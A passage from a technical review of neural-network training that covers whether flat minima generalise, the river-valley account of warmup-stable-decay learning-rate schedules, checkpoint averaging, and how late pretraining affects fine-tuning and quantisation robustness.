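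Rescaling does change the Hessian: entries for pairs of first-layer weights fall a hundredfold, entries for pairs of second-layer weights rise a hundredfold, and mixed entries stay the same. The two-weight example becomes such a network if we put a ReLU between u and v. Rescaling then moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The diagonal entries of the Hessian go from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100, and the sharpness rises from 2 to 100.01.

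Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make almost any minimum as sharp as we like without changing the network's predictions. So if one solution predicts better than another, the better one has an equally good copy that is sharper than the worse one.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition has a different problem, because it makes all minima equally flat. In the two-weight example, the points where uv is within 0.1 of 1 form a band along the curve. The area of this band between u = 1 and u = U is 0.2 ln U, which grows without limit as U increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network also has infinite volume, unless all the weights in a layer are zero.

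Rescaling is also the clearest available test of whether sharpness itself affects test accuracy. In the example, it changes sharpness fiftyfold without changing accuracy, so raw sharpness alone cannot determine accuracy. Among the solutions that optimisers actually reach, however, flatter ones could still tend to predict better.

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on MNIST, rescaled its weights about 500 epochs after it had fitted the training data, and continued training. The sharpness jumped, then quickly fell. The network briefly stopped fitting the data perfectly before SGD returned it to nearly the same function. This is some evidence that ordinary training rarely ends at the extremely sharp rescaled copies in Dinh and colleagues' argument.

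### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to disturb each weight in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues proposed such a measure, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define one version as the largest value of

L(θ + δ) − L(θ), subject to Σ(δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

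Near a minimum and for small ρ, adaptive sharpness is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|θᵢθⱼ|. In the two-weight example, every entry of that matrix is 1 everywhere on the curve uv = 1. The largest eigenvalue is always 2, so adaptive sharpness is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

This solves the rescaling problem for ReLU networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues show that it also covers the main rescalings in modern residual networks and, approximately, in transformers. Zhang and colleagues point out that several other measures correct only for rescaling a whole layer, so rescaling individual neurons still changes their values.

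Under cross-entropy, adaptive sharpness still falls, as ordinary sharpness does, when a classifier that fits its data becomes more confident. Zhang and colleagues' network became flatter in this way during the roughly 500 epochs between fitting the data and the rescaling, although the predictions they tracked did not change. Dividing the network's outputs by their standard deviation across classes removes this effect.

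No single measure of flatness suits all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each coefficient βⱼ is a product uⱼvⱼ. When the disturbances to the weights are suitably scaled, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the |βⱼ|, and the worst rise is proportional to the largest |βⱼ|. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (2, 2, 2) (3 against 6), but sharper in the worst direction (3 against 2). The average measure is a good guide when the true coefficients are sparse, and the worst-case measure is a good guide when they are dense, so choosing between the measures requires already knowing something about the true coefficients.

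### Correlations across many networks

If flatter solutions tend to be better in practice, sharpness should predict how well networks generalise. Researchers usually test this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network generalises worse, minus the share in which it generalises better.

The best-known evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, and stopped each run at a cross-entropy of about 0.01. Of the more than 40 measures they compared, those based on sharpness predicted generalisation best overall. A version that disturbs each weight in proportion to its size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with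 the gap between training and test error, so it ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly.

The correlation depended on which setting varied. It was 0.82 for depth and 0.76 for the learning rate, but only 0.30 for the choice of optimiser and 0.15 for dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The figure for optimisers is low partly because the optimisers differed little. Even the true gap with a little random noise added had a correlation of only 0.37 in that comparison.

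Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting can affect sharpness and generalisation separately, making the two correlate even though neither causes the other. They tried to reduce this problem by comparing networks that differed in one setting at a time, but describe this as only a small step towards identifying causes.

A measure's average performance can also hide failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same set, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In at least one experimental setting, each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

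Zhang and colleagues tested how the optimiser affects the relation between flatness and generalisation. They trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied test accuracy by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to predict better, but the relation was loose. With Adam, or with a variant of SGD designed to favour flat regions, the relation could fail to hold, even though the networks generalised about as well as those trained with plain SGD. The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect on the relation for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

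The probability that a network with random weights computes the same function as the trained network predicted test accuracy more reliably than flatness did. It tracked test accuracy with every optimiser tested, and rescaling the weights cannot change it because it depends only on the function. However, the experiments varied accuracy artificially, by adding wrong labels, so the result may not carry over to the small differences between well-tuned optimisers.

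Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern networks. In the table, a positive correlation means flatter networks had lower test error. CLIP is a model trained on images with captions, and BERT is a language model.

| Networks | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful relation on ImageNet; negative on sketches and other unusual images |
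| 50 BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 |

The BERT models' error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not distinguish the good models from the bad.

The ImageNet networks may have been too far from a minimum, so the CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with at most 1% training error. ResNets trained with the same data augmentation showed a strong positive correlation, but it disappeared when the comparison included networks trained with different augmentation.

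The learning rate explains much of this pattern. In the CIFAR-10 runs, higher learning rates led to lower adaptive sharpness. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatter solutions tend to be more accurate. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high learning rate damages features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so flatter solutions tend to do worse on unusual images. Jiang and colleagues' positive result could partly reflect the same confound, since they trained small convolutional networks from scratch.

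Zhang and Louis (2025) extended the criticism to many other measures computed from finished networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and changed only the optimiser or learning rate, which barely affected test error. The path norm, a measure of the size of the weights that is unaffected by rescaling between layers, was around 10⁵ with SGD on small training sets. With Adam at the same learning rate it was near 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to at least 10⁵.

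Zhang and Louis also tested a measure closer to flatness, based on how much random noise the weights can tolerate. It was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. They accept that a measure should change when an optimiser changes a network's predictions. They recommend comparing networks at matched stages of training, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, and checking that the measure does not keep changing after the predictions have settled.

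### Flat solutions that only memorise

Rescaling can produce sharp networks that predict well, but this leaves open whether the flattest networks always do. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that the answer depends on small details of the architecture.

Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Two of the networks have simplified normalisation layers. One uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output across examples, and the other uses layer normalisation, which rescales all the outputs for each example.

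| Network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Does the network trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation requires a specially structured training set, though SAM also succeeded without one. Low sharpness is an advantage for the network without bias terms, because the flattest fits can learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while a kernel predictor needs on the order of d².

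A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input. With bias terms, the network can use a separate neuron for each training example, with the bias set so that the neuron responds only to that example. The network then fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Without bias terms this is impossible, because a neuron that gives zero for an input x will respond to −x, unless x lies on the neuron's boundary.

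The memorising network can be as flat as one that has learned the rule. At a perfect fit, the trace is

tr(H) = (2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where n is the number of training examples. Each squared gradient is at least 2√(d + 1), so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3, when d = 30. Both networks reach this minimum. The trace depends only on what happens at the training examples, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that outputs zero everywhere else.

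In the experiment with bias terms, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but predicted new data much worse. SAM's test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. Lowering sharpness did not improve generalisation in this experiment and may have harmed it.

The layer normalisation result poses a different problem for the hypothesis. Some solutions that memorise the training data have the lowest possible trace there too, yet SAM found a solution that generalises almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led it to that solution. These experiments used small networks on an artificial task, but they show that SAM can lower sharpness and improve accuracy without the lower sharpness fully explaining the improvement.

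*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM as a way to improve generalisation by lowering the loss and its sharpness together. When Zhou and colleagues switched to SAM late in training on real images, sharpness and test error both fell. This is strong evidence that SAM caused both changes, but it does not show that one change caused the other.

Penalising a measure directly, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did with the Fisher trace, comes closer to testing whether the measure affects generalisation. Jiang and colleagues explain that even this can mislead, because a penalty can make training harder, which could hide a real benefit. They also note that if the optimiser already keeps the measure low, adding a penalty may have no effect even though the measure matters.

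### Robustness to changes in the weights

Sharpness is linked much more directly to robustness than to generalisation. Near a minimum, it determines how much a small change to the weights, of a given length, can raise the training loss at most.

Rescaling does not contradict this claim, because it does make a network more fragile. In the two-weight example, adding 0.1 to v raises the loss from zero to 0.005 at (1, 1), but to 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The difference disappears if the disturbance is proportional to the weight, since increasing v by 10% raises the loss to 0.005 at both points. Ordinary sharpness is therefore the better guide to the effect of fixed-size disturbances, while adaptive sharpness is the better guide to the effect of proportional ones, such as rounding every weight to the same number of significant digits.

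The effects of larger weight changes need to be measured experimentally, because the quadratic approximation can fail. Further training also moves the weights in particular directions, and the curvature along those directions may differ from both the largest eigenvalue and the average. In language models, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* found that pretraining with SAM reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, even though the loss before fine-tuning was similar or worse. Flatter solutions can therefore be useful even when they do not predict better before fine-tuning.

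## What lowering the learning rate does at the end of training

Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops sharply once the learning rate starts to fall. A cosine schedule produces no such drop, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that its improvement slows down at the end. The sharp drop could mean that the last steps find a much better solution, or that a better solution was already close by and the high learning rate kept the weights from settling there. Here, "late phase" means the decay phase of the schedule. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

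### The river-valley account

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss landscape of a language model resembles a deep valley with steep walls and a gently sloping riverbed. In this picture, gradient noise makes the weights bounce between the walls while they move slowly downstream. A high learning rate speeds up the movement downstream but also widens the bouncing, which keeps the loss high. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing shrinks and the weights settle near the riverbed.

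A loss with two weights is enough to show this:

L(x, y) = ½ · 10x² + ½ · 0.01y².

Here x measures the position across the valley and y the position along it. Suppose that gradient noise ξ, with variance σ² = 100, acts only on x. Each step of SGD gives

x ← (1 − 10η)x − ηξ.

The average of x² settles at the value v where the shrinkage balances the new noise, v = (1 − 10η)²v + η²σ². The noise part of the loss is 5v, which works out as

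ησ² / (4 − 20η).

This is 0.263 at η = 0.01 and 0.025 at η = 0.001, so cutting the learning rate tenfold removes about 90% of it. The table shows a run that starts at y = 20, with the bouncing already settled at the higher rate.

| | Floor part | Noise part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.000 | 0.263 | 2.263 |
| 200 steps at η = 0.01 | 1.922 | 0.263 | 2.185 |
| 200 steps at η = 0.001 | 1.992 | 0.029 | 2.021 |
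| 2,000 steps at η = 0.01 | 1.341 | 0.263 | 1.604 |
| 2,000 steps at η = 0.001 | 1.922 | 0.025 | 1.947 |
| 1,800 steps at η = 0.01, then 200 at η = 0.001 | 1.390 | 0.029 | 1.419 |

Cutting the learning rate at the start lowers the loss three times as much over the first 200 steps as keeping it high, even though the weights barely move along the valley floor. By step 2,000, however, the run with the early cut has a much higher loss than the run that kept the high rate. The best of these runs keeps the rate high for 1,800 steps and cuts it for the last 200.

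Wen and colleagues prove a general version for a straight river, with noise that is equally strong in every steep direction and absent along the river. Progress downstream depends on the sum of the learning rates, and the noise part of the loss is proportional to the current rate and to the number of steep directions. Their constant for the stable phase, ½ησ² per steep direction, is about twice what the quadratic gives, but the proportionality is the same. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that momentum damps the oscillations across the valley, which permits a higher learning rate and so faster progress downstream.

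### Looking for the valley in real networks

If the weights bounce between two walls, the loss midway between two checkpoints should be lower than at either one. Wen and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and found that the loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. They then went back to the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the rate over the next 5 billion tokens. This time, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the start of the decay to its end.

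Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found both patterns again in a language model with 160 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens, and in a convolutional network with 334,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. They stopped training the convolutional network before it fitted its data perfectly, to keep the comparison fair. The valley shape therefore also appears outside transformers and text.

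A dip in the loss between two checkpoints is good evidence of bouncing but weaker evidence of a river, because two noisy points in an ordinary round bowl would also have a lower midpoint. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, by Dremov and colleagues, gives more specific support for a river. It plots the loss along two directions, one from the start of the decay phase to its end and one given by ten ordinary optimiser steps. The two were almost at right angles. A valley ran along the first direction when the decay began, faded midway, and had become a simple basin by the end.

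Belloni and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation, from Schaipp and colleagues (2025), that doesn't involve a valley. Over a warmup-stable-decay run, the loss of a real language model has nearly the same shape as a standard upper bound on the loss of SGD for convex functions. Neural network losses are not convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that at nearly every point they sampled along the path, stepping against the gradient would have brought the weights closer to where they ended, as it would for a convex function. The two explanations are compatible, since the quadratic valley above is itself convex, but the river-valley account explains more about where the drop in loss comes from.

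Wen and colleagues also suggest why text might produce such a valley. Some next words are almost certain and others are wide open. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and a model learns to predict the name from the city. At the best fit, the trace of the Hessian for one city is

1 − Σ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the probability of name j. A city where one name has probability 0.99 and another 0.01 has a trace of 0.02, while a city with ten equally common names has a trace of 0.9. Unpredictable words therefore form the steep walls, and predictable ones the gentle floor.

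They checked this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences about such cities, once with a constant learning rate and once with decay. Decay helped more with the less predictable cities, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between a city's entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and the gain from decay. On the predictable cities, the model trained with decay was slightly worse on average. These results fit the theory, but the language is artificial and the correlation is moderate.

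### The shape and length of the decay

A decay phase has to remove noise without giving up too much progress along the valley floor. Dremov and colleagues measured both effects in a language model with 210 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 26,400 steps (2.7 billion tokens), then tried different decay curves over the next 6,600 steps, bringing the total to 3.4 billion tokens. For each curve, they repeated the decay with the same data in different random orders.

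Let m̄ be the average of the final weights of these runs, and m* a better reference model, which they obtained by averaging runs with a much longer decay phase (6 billion tokens in total). They split the gap to the reference model into two parts:

- bias = L(m̄) − L(m*);
- variance = the average loss of the separate runs − L(m̄).

In the river-valley account, the variance comes mostly from how high up the valley walls separate runs end, because averaging the runs cancels their independent displacements. The bias comes mostly from how far the runs still have to travel downstream.

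Decay curves that kept the learning rate high for longer led to less bias and more variance. The best compromises were a square-root curve, 1 − √s, where s runs from 0 to 1 over the decay phase, and a straight line that starts with a sudden drop to 70% of the peak rate. Halfway through the decay, the rate is at 29% of its peak on the square-root curve and 35% on the straight line. The curve 1 − s², which is still at 75% of the peak at that point, left too much variance. The same pattern appeared in a model with 60 million weights and on a second dataset.

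Changing AdamW's averaging constants during the decay phase made about as much difference as changing the learning rate curve. High values of β₂, which average the squared gradients over more steps, usually worked best. Varying only the curve in an experiment can therefore make it seem more important than it is.

The best length of the decay depends on the network. In Wen and colleagues' language models, decay phases of 8% to 12% of the run gave almost the same final loss. Belloni and colleagues used 20% for their language model, but their convolutional network needed at least 35% to match a cosine schedule. They do not explain the difference. The timing can matter more than the length. When Wen and colleagues started a 6% decay just after a spike in the loss, the final loss was 0.02 higher than with an 8% decay that avoided the spike.

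### Averaging weights instead

If the high-rate weights are scattered around the valley floor, averaging them should give a point close to the floor without changing the learning rate. Building on work by Polyak and Juditsky from 1992, Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018. They averaged the weights that SGD visits late in training at a high constant or cyclical rate, and reported wider minima and better generalisation. More recently, researchers working on language models have usually averaged a few saved checkpoints, which they call merging.

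In the quadratic valley, the live weights have a loss of 1.604 after 2,000 steps at η = 0.01. Averaging the last ten checkpoints, saved 40 steps apart, gives an expected loss of 1.417, almost the same as the 1.419 from cutting the rate for the last 200 steps. If the ten checkpoints are 200 steps apart, the expected loss is 1.637, which is worse than not averaging. The noise cancels just as well, but the average now includes weights from much earlier in training, when they were further back along the valley.

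Averaging checkpoints resembles decaying the learning rate because both give later updates less weight. *WSM* writes each checkpoint as the starting parameters plus all the updates since. In an equal average of five successive checkpoints, the updates between the first two appear in four of the five, those in the next interval in three, and so on. The average therefore equals the first checkpoint plus the updates from the four intervals multiplied by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is a linear decay in four stages. *WSM* also gives the reverse rule, for choosing checkpoint weights that imitate any given decay curve.

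The match is not exact, because the updates in the average come from the high-rate path. In a real decay phase, the optimiser computes each gradient at the new, calmer position, so the later updates are different. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) puts the difference this way: decay shrinks the noisy path itself, while averaging smooths the path afterwards. On a quadratic the two can still reach nearly the same place. With a steep direction of curvature a and the decay schedule η/(2 + tηa), its formula gives

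x = [(2 − ηa)x₀ − η(ξ₀ + … + ξₜ₋₁)] / (2 + (t − 1)ηa)

after t steps. Every noise term has the same weight, however early it arrived. For large t, x is close to the mean of the noise divided by −a, and averaging all the positions of a constant-rate run gives the same limit.

Large-scale results mostly support this. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team took a model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active for each token, and split the training run in two at 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept a constant learning rate and the other lowered it, each for 250 billion more tokens. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch were clearly better than the decaying model at first and about equal to it later. On HumanEval, a programming test, merging alone raised the constant-rate model's score from 31.1 to 36.6.

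The team also found that averaging over too long a window can hurt performance. At 204 billion tokens, when the weights were still changing quickly, merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave worse results than not merging. This effect faded later in training, as expected if progress along the valley floor slows.

WSM reported that merging checkpoints gave higher benchmark scores than decaying the learning rate. Its model had 16.3 billion weights and had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. After another 400 billion tokens of selected, high-quality data, the average benchmark score was 63.95 with merging and 62.67 with decay. But the merged model had a higher language-modelling loss, 0.697 against 0.675. The paper interprets the higher scores despite the higher loss as better generalisation.

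The change of data may also explain merging's advantage. The merged run learned from the high-quality text at the full learning rate, while the decaying run learned from much of it at a low rate. When WSM compared the two methods without switching data, at several points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, merging closely matched decay, but its advantage was smaller. The headline scores also come from each method's best checkpoint, which can favour the method with more checkpoints to choose from.

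*Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found a similar result in smaller models, with 150 and 300 million weights, trained on up to 32 times the usual compute-optimal amount of text. With weight averaging, a learning rate that stayed constant or fell as 1/√t reached about the same final loss as a well-tuned cosine schedule.

If decay and averaging remove the same noise, using both should add little. Consistent with this, WSM found no improvement from merging checkpoints within a decay phase or from decaying a merged model. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that merging helped less as the learning rate fell, in models of up to 2 billion weights. It also proves that when N checkpoints that are far enough apart are merged, the average squared distance from the floor falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

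They also report that successive merged checkpoints lie almost on a straight line, which captures over 94% of their variance, and take this line to be the river. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each merged checkpoint averages eight checkpoints and shares seven of them with its neighbour. Even a random walk in many dimensions would put about 96% of the variance of five such averages on one line. Moving further along the line also lowered the validation loss, with both AdamW and Muon. This is better evidence, since a random direction would not be expected to lower the loss.

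Averaging does not replace further training. Dremov and colleagues ran four decay phases from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the four final models. The average was better than the individual models for every decay curve, but a single longer run on all the same data was better still. Averaging can cancel the runs' noise but not add up their progress along the valley floor.

### Whether decay selects a solution

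Earlier work attributes better generalisation to the timing of decay. Ren, Ma and Ying (2024), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. From epoch 200 onwards, they started separate runs from this one at a rate of 0.01, each lasting another 1,000 epochs. Once the training loss had levelled off, the timing of the cut hardly affected the final training loss, but later cuts gave a lower test loss.

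The proposed explanation is that the high rate keeps the weights moving along the set of minimisers, towards the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If this is right, the high-rate phase selects the solution, and lowering the rate ends that selection. The movement takes about 1/η² steps, like the drift under label noise. The proof covers a model that computes ‖w‖^γ w·x, where γ stands in for depth. It assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, whereas batch noise vanishes at a perfect fit. In the experiment, branches that started later had also trained for longer in total, which could account for part of their advantage.

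*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar effect between valleys. In its model, SGD hops between a sharper and a flatter valley early in training until it freezes into one of them. A higher learning rate or stronger noise delays the freezing and makes the flatter valley more likely. Lowering the rate before the freezing point could change which valley the run ends in. In a long pretraining run, the decay phase probably starts well after that point, since the loss falls smoothly along the straight line between the weights at the start and end of the decay.

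For language models, most of the evidence suggests that decay reveals progress already made. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate text by repairing corrupted tokens. Decay lowered the loss by about 2.45% regardless of the length of the run, and the best learning rate and batch size were the same with and without it. The improvement held in models of up to 10 billion weights, although the team extrapolated the loss without decay for the largest ones. Such a constant gain would be surprising if decay led to very different solutions from different starting points.

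A short decay does not leave the model at a solution that hampers later pretraining. Wen and colleagues decayed the learning rate, raised it back to its peak and continued training from the decayed weights, in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. At 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, the loss after each decay was within 0.006 of the loss from a separate cosine run planned for that length. Using two cosine cycles in a row instead raised the loss by 0.04 in a model with 0.6 billion weights, which Wen and colleagues attribute to spending too long at a low rate. Whether decay affects fine-tuning on different data is a separate question.

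Decay still influences which point in the valley the model reaches. In both of Belloni and colleagues' networks, sharpness rose as the learning rate fell, which is what happens when a lower rate raises the 2/η limit on sharpness, so the lower loss came with a sharper solution. The weights also moved in more steeply curved directions early in the decay phase than just before it.

The decay curve also changes how much the model retains from each part of the data. Dremov and colleagues measured the loss on past training batches in their original order. Before the decay phase, the model did best on the batches it had seen most recently. Afterwards it did best on somewhat earlier batches, because the learning rate was almost zero when it trained on the last ones.

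## Effects of late training on fine-tuning and quantisation

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before deploying it, training it further on a smaller dataset such as example conversations. They often also quantise it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Both steps change the weights, so the curvature of the loss around the pretrained weights can matter later even if it does not affect the pretrained model's predictions. Here, the late phase means the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is falling.

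### A better base model can be worse after fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights and public checkpoints from its whole pretraining run. The base model kept improving until the run ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the final model did worse than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

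Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The damage depended on the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task but also made the model lose more of its other abilities. They saw no overtraining in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

An earlier paper, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), seems to point the other way. It found that models did better on later tasks if they kept training after their pretraining loss had converged, and it attributed this to the implicit bias of the training algorithm. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because pretraining on web text rarely reaches convergence. In both studies, pretraining loss alone was a poor guide to how useful a model would be after further training.

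### How curvature affects forgetting

Let L be the pretraining loss, θ the pretrained weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues start from the second-order approximation

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

After long pretraining the gradient is usually small, so the rise in pretraining loss is about

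½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how steeply the loss curves along the way. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting.

The direction in which the weights move can matter more than the sharpness of the minimum. In the two-weight example, adding 0.1 to v raises the loss to 0.08 at the sharp minimum (4, 0.25) and to 0.005 at the flatter one, (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to u instead raises it to 0.0003 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flatter one. The largest eigenvalue describes only the worst direction, and the trace only the average effect of random noise (a rise of ½s²tr(H) for noise with variance s² in every weight). Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so neither measure necessarily predicts its effect.

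The formula shows how overtraining could happen. The pretraining loss after fine-tuning is the base model's loss plus the rise caused by fine-tuning. As pretraining goes on, the base loss falls more and more slowly. If κ keeps growing, the rise eventually outweighs this improvement, and it does so sooner when fine-tuning moves the weights further.

### More text or a lower learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints cannot show why sensitivity grows, because later checkpoints had both seen more text and trained at a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate still did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, perplexity on pretraining text fell and then rose as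 the runs got longer.

This removes the difference in final learning rate but not every effect of the schedule. All these runs used a cosine schedule, which keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training. The longest run therefore used 32 times as many tokens at these low rates as the shortest.

Springer and colleagues also show how sensitivity could grow without any change in the learning rate. In their model, a two-layer linear network W₁W₂ learns a d × d matrix one singular value at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a singular value σ removes σ² from the loss. It also adds weights of size √σ to both layers, and noise with variance γ² in every weight then does more damage, by 2dγ²σ. The overall change in the loss after adding noise is

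σ(2dγ² − σ).

For d = 10 and γ = 0.2, learning a singular value lowers the loss after noise only if the value is above 0.8. Learning a value of 3 lowers this loss by 6.6 and learning a value of 1 lowers it by 0.2, but learning a value of 0.5 raises it by 0.15. The values learned after that are smaller, so learning them raises the loss further.

Rofin and colleagues attribute sensitivity more to the learning rate than to the amount of training text. They examined released checkpoints of five models, including SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), both trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. If sensitivity came mainly from the amount of text, it should have grown steadily through the stable phase.

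Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues takes too much computation for models of this size, so Rofin and colleagues used a proxy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For small noise, the average divergence is about half the noise variance times the Fisher trace, so the proxy is closer to the Hessian's trace than to its largest eigenvalue. However, it closely followed the largest eigenvalue during the pretraining of Pythia-14m, a model small enough to compute both.

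In SmolLM3 and Apertus, the estimated sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned each SmolLM3 checkpoint for 500 steps. At high fine-tuning rates, forgetting suddenly increased at the checkpoints where the pretraining rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more from those checkpoints onward.

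The timing fits their explanation, but they say they technically cannot claim causality. Developers often change the data when they lower the learning rate, as the developers of OLMo 2 did, and either change could affect the weights. Rofin and colleagues tried to test this by continuing SmolLM3 from a stable-phase checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. The estimated sharpness did not rise in either run, and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it. The decay covered about 2 billion tokens, roughly 1/500 as many as the decay in SmolLM3's original run.

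Smaller models give better evidence that the decay itself raises curvature. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and branched off several decays from points along the run. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian rose rapidly in each decay, and all of the 25 largest eigenvalues increased. While the rate was constant, only the largest eigenvalue rose, and only early on. Because the branches share their earlier training and use the same dataset, a change of data cannot explain the rise during the decays.

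### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay makes a model more fragile, leaving it out might help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 350 billion tokens and models with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. One model of each size kept a constant learning rate after warmup. The others followed cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at zero or a tenth of the peak rate. The team then fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3, a mixture of instruction data, at a range of learning rates and kept the version of each with the best AlpacaEval score.

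Before fine-tuning, the models trained without decay had a higher validation loss than those trained with the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 for the smaller model and 0.127 for the larger one. After fine-tuning, the models without decay had the higher average score. The table compares them with the decaying schedule that did best after fine-tuning.

| Test after fine-tuning | 1 billion weights, decay | 1 billion weights, no decay | 8 billion weights, decay | 8 billion weights, no decay |
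|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9 | 84.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.9 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| MMLU | 36.6 | 35.9 | 42.8 | 42.7 |
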